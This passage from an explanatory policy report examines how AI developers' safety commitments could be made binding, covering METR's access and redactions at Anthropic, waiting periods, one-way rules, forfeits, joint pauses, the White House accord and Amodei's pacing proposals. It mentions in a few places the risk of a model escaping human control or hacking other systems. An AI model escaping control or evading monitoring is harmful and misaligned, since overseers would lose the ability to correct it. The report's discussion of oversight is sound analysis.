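| Pilot with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, early 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and non-public evidence | Each company approved the use of its non-public evidence but had no editorial control |
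| Study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | METR could state its overall conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Internal tools and everyday conversations with staff | METR, apart from redactions in fixed categories |

The written terms of an evaluation do not determine how much a company will withhold. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions from the GPT-5 evaluation did not change its conclusions or tone. In posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR explained that the companies in the pilot approved which non-public evidence it could use. Even so, METR found that hardly any important information was missing. But at Anthropic that autumn, METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative.

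### Reporting is not blocking

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because American bank regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, while METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. But METR can publish its findings, which American bank examiners generally cannot do.

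Suppose METR's staff learn informally that Anthropic plans to delete a safeguard the following week. They can ask about the plan, argue against it and perhaps write about it later with some details removed, but they cannot delay the board's vote. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover them either, because they work for METR, not Anthropic.

Careful reporting also takes time. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models almost four months later, and a company can train or release several models in that time.

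METR said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, also worries about the recent enthusiasm for having outsiders verify companies' commitments. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict then rests largely on judgement, which other experts cannot test unless they can see the evidence.

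On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report from METR's November study. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, repeated its concern about helping other developers speed up. White accepted that withholding material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

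Byrne (2026), replying the same day under the same title, pointed out that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. Byrne gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide a confidential copy. The company could answer that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. METR's staff have already seen the evidence, but they cannot reveal what Anthropic redacted.

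## Designs for commitments that cannot be dropped at will

No leading AI developer appears to have given an outsider a veto over changes to its safety framework. But legislatures, clothing brands and mining companies have accepted rules that they could not drop on their own, and AI developers could copy several of these arrangements. Each one takes away some of management's power to revise the rules, including its power to correct mistakes.

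### Making the company wait

The mildest design is a waiting period between announcing a looser rule and applying it. A developer could write into its safety framework that looser rules take effect 90 days after publication, while stricter rules take effect immediately. No one could veto the change, but employees, customers and legislators would have three months to respond before the company did anything the old rule forbade.

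Constitutions use waiting periods to restrain politicians who might profit from a change. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can replace the members who cast the first vote. A company could likewise require its board to vote again after the 90 days, once the directors had heard the objections.

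A 90-day wait before a rule can be changed does little harm if the rule is merely inconvenient. But if a required filter turned out to block doctors treating people in an epidemic, 90 days would be far too long. The framework would need an emergency exception, which would give management a reason to declare emergencies. The waiting period would also have to apply to its own deletion, or management could delete it first and then drop the rule without waiting.

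### Rules that can tighten but not loosen

Under a one-way rule, management can make its promises stricter whenever it likes but needs someone else's consent to relax them. The US Clean Water Act works roughly like this. A factory that renews its permit to discharge waste generally cannot get weaker limits than it had before. There are exceptions for technical mistakes and for new information that would have justified weaker limits originally, so the regulator can correct errors without relaxing limits whenever they are inconvenient.

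For an AI developer, the consent could come from a trust or from a supermajority of the board. A supermajority makes it hard for one faction to act alone, as with amendments to the US Constitution, which usually take two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. If relaxing Anthropic's safety policy took five of the board's seven votes, the founders' three directors would need two of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's four, and the trust's directors would need one of the founders'. With a simple majority, the founders' directors need only one of the trust's.

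Someone also has to decide which changes loosen a commitment. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed the promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports, and a company could describe such a package as stricter overall. So the rule would have to apply to each provision separately and cover changes to definitions and thresholds.

### Clauses in the corporate charter

A safety framework is easy to amend partly because it is only a policy. A company's charter is harder to change. In Delaware, the board and the shareholders must normally both approve an amendment, and the charter can also require the consent of whoever holds a special share.

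U.S. Steel has had a golden share since Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025. The share lets the American president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. An AI developer could issue a similar share to a trust or charity, and would then need the holder's approval before loosening its safety framework in any way.

A charter is a poor place for technical thresholds, which may need changing several times a year. It is better suited to a single sentence about who must consent. The company might still escape that requirement by merging into another company or moving its most advanced work to an affiliate with a different charter, so the clause would have to cover those moves too. Another drawback of U.S. Steel's share is that its holder may use it for purposes unrelated to the original promise.

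### Contracts and forfeits

After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, more than 200 clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions. The brands promised to help make their suppliers' factories safe, and the unions could take them to binding arbitration if they did not. The unions brought two cases and settled both, one for $2.3 million.

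The unions were well suited to this role because their members worked in the factories. It is less clear who should hold a contract on behalf of everyone an AI model might harm. A developer could sign with several independent charities and pay their legal costs in advance, so that it could not get out of the contract by winning over or wearing down just one of them. The contract should also have an end date, after which both sides could reconsider terms that no longer made sense.

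Companies sometimes make binding commitments to a regulator. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers for five years. It then left the choice screen out of an update for 14 months, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. Only the Commission could release Microsoft from the commitment, so Microsoft could not have avoided the fine by rewriting its promise. But millions of people went without the choice screen during those 14 months, and outsiders would find it much harder to notice that an AI developer had skipped a safety test.

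A company can also put up money that it will lose if it breaks or withdraws its promise. American coal companies generally have to post a bond before opening a surface mine, and the regulator can keep the bond if they fail to restore the land. Some states let large companies give their own guarantee instead of a bond, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer should therefore hand over the money in advance.

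The forfeit has to cover withdrawal as well as breach. In the earlier cost model, a company stood to gain 100 by abandoning a promise, and would lose 30 by revising it openly or 80 by breaching it. If it forfeited another 80 in either case, it would lose 110 or 160, which is more than it would gain, so it would keep the promise as long as silent revision was impossible. If the forfeit applied only to breach, the company would revise openly, losing 30 to gain 100.

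A forfeit leaves a company more flexibility than a veto does, because the company can still drop the commitment if it is willing to pay. But a company racing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars might pay a very large forfeit without much hesitation. It might also offer the recipient a smaller sum to cancel the agreement, as Schelling's house buyer could have done.

### Promises that depend on rivals

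Anthropic argued in February 2026 that a long pause by one company would only let careless rivals set the pace of AI development. A joint promise that binds no company until the others have joined avoids that problem.

Suppose five developers each consider signing the sentence "We will pause for three months if all five of us sign." A developer's signature makes a difference only if the other four have signed, and it then determines whether all five pause or none do. A developer that prefers a joint pause to no pause loses nothing by signing, even if it would never pause alone. Several companies have said they would support a pause that everyone joined, so this design would test whether they meant it.

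The weakness of this design is that one refusal releases all five developers. They could lower the requirement to four, but then each would prefer to be the one left outside. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, adopted in 1997, had a similar condition. It could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including rich countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It took effect in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Canada later withdrew on a year's notice when it was far from meeting its target.

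A joint pause also needs verification, because a company that secretly kept training while its rivals paused would gain more than one that broke a promise only it had made. Evaluators inside every company could help check compliance. American competition law is another obstacle. A court might treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as a cartel, so the developers would probably want the government's approval first.

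### The White House accord

Six companies made a joint promise of a much weaker kind on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The title is broader than it sounds, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

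1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

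The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These are sensible measures, and if every signatory adopted them, some would have much better oversight than before. But the accord does not require anyone to pause, and it leaves the companies in charge of their own safety frameworks.

The outside auditor is the main form of verification. Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer with an auditor who examines very little. Wheeler wants more than self-regulation. Londono (2026), who works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono considers the accord a step towards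 an industry standard but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

The accord has no stated penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Presumably it has none for leaving either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The government could still punish a company for leaving, for example by withholding contracts, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that it might also punish a company for keeping a promise.

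The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Companies have since made more joint pledges. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted the principles.

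### Licences, legal minimums and the power to block

Governments can go further and make some promises impossible to drop. A legal minimum sets a standard that no framework may fall below. A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts, so the regulator doesn't have to discover a breach afterwards. Aircraft makers work under both kinds of rule, and they cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design.

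In June 2026 Amodei proposed the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulating AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compulsory outside testing of large models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tests could be run by a government agency or by private bodies that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only in those four areas and with safeguards against political favouritism.

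The aviation comparison also shows how a company can weaken a licence without breaking the law. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators criticised both Boeing and the FAA's oversight. The strength of an AI licence would similarly depend on who did the testing and who paid them.

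By September, Amodei was also arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that developers need to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The November sequel set out five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to undergo outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could stop training as well as releases through a defined administrative process.

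The remaining principle was a limit on how quickly AI could improve itself. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under the proposal, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This wait delays the use of a model, whereas the 90-day notice described above delays a change to a rule.

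Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic alone decides when training has ended, whether a model "advances the frontier of capabilities", and which research is "aimed at improving" future models. The last decision may be hard to make, because a team that used the new model to run safety tests faster might also speed up everyone else's work.

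Forecasters have tried to estimate how much time such a wait would gain. The table uses medians from the AI Futures Project (Lifland's group) and results from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
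|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The wait applies to each new model, so the total delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait. The delay is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock contrast four months with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Both sets of figures come from the same group's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

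Lifland welcomed the 14-day trial as useful practice and wanted a longer wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and said Amodei's offer was like slowing down to 85.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October, between Amodei's two autumn essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which showed what the company was privately asking Congress for. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or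 over $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other agency could suspend a model.

| | June essay | Draft bill leaked in October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | An agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | An agency, or outside bodies that it licenses |
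| What can the government block? | Release | Release or use | Release, training and internal use |
| How does it block a model? | By finding the risk unacceptable in light of outside tests | By winning a court order | Through a defined administrative process |

Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer wrote that Anthropic's draft was weaker because it let evaluators certify themselves and made models much harder to block. Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Developers could pay evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result, but they could still choose a lenient evaluator next time.

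One advantage of involving a court is that a judge can stop an official from blocking a model to punish its developer, which Anthropic had recent reason to worry about. But the draft also made it hard to block a dangerous model. A court case may take too long once the danger is imminent, and an official who went to court earlier would not have met the draft's standard.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. California might have lost parts of SB 53, which requires both disclosure and incident reports. Anthropic told lawmakers that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the wording. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz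 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. The November position is closer to what Amodei advocated in June than to the draft, so either the criticism prompted the change or the draft never matched what he wanted.

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities may be more willing to pass a strict law, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions. But Trump has resisted new safety rules, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

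### Three designs applied to Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. The table applies three of the designs to that decision, assuming each was already in force and Anthropic obeyed it.

| Design | Delayed | Blocked | Left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day wait, then a second board vote | The end of the promise, until 25 May | Nothing, unless the directors changed their minds | The decision about training in November |
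| One-way rule, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent | The end of the promise, while the trustees considered it | The end of the promise, if they refused | The new Risk Reports, and the old exception for careless rivals |
| Promise that binds only if OpenAI, Google and Meta make it too | Nothing | Nothing | Everything, because the promise would not have been in force |

The 90-day wait might have mattered more than the table suggests. The trust's directors became a majority of the board on 14 April, day 49. At the second vote, they could have refused to confirm the change if they all objected and Jay Kreps had not yet resigned. Kreps left in May, so the outcome could have depended on whether he resigned a few days before or after the vote.

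Under the one-way rule, the trustees could have accepted the Risk Reports and rejected the rest of the rewrite. The old promise would still have been in force in November, when Anthropic met its threshold for accelerated AI research, and could have forced the company to pause. But no trustee is known to have opposed the rewrite, and they might have agreed to all of it.

The conditional promise would not have stopped anything in February, but people who joined Anthropic because of it would have known that it did not yet bind anyone. It might also have put some pressure on the other three companies, since each could have been the one whose refusal kept it from taking effect.

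### The case against binding

A binding rule can preserve a mistake. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920 and needed another amendment to lift the ban almost 14 years later. Binding rules for AI can become outdated sooner because the technology changes so quickly. In June, Amodei explained that he had favoured only transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Rules written then might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to control.

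This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a charter or contract. It is less persuasive against requiring someone else's consent to relax them, particularly if that person must agree when new evidence shows that the rule was wrong. A company could also bind itself for two years at a time, which would let it make each new promise with better information, although it could also let a promise lapse just as keeping it became burdensome.

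The people who hold the veto may be no wiser than management. The trustees of Anthropic's trust choose their own successors, and a charity with a right to sue may care more about its donors than about the public. Veto holders can also block a safety improvement by mistake if it involves relaxing one rule to strengthen another. A government has more democratic legitimacy, but it could use its power to block models to threaten companies in unrelated disputes. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make contested judgments about risk, but he still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which should require fewer such judgments.

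The hardest objection is that rivals outside the rule could catch up. ABC News reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day wait delayed American developers by the four months that Gould and Bostock estimate, and Chinese developers did not slow down, that lead would shrink by between a third and two-thirds. If the rule bound only one American company, that company would lose its place much sooner.

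Amodei concludes that the United States should slow down only as much as its lead allows, and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead could provide. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If those talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Neither plan can work through company promises alone, because no American developer can commit its Chinese rivals to anything.
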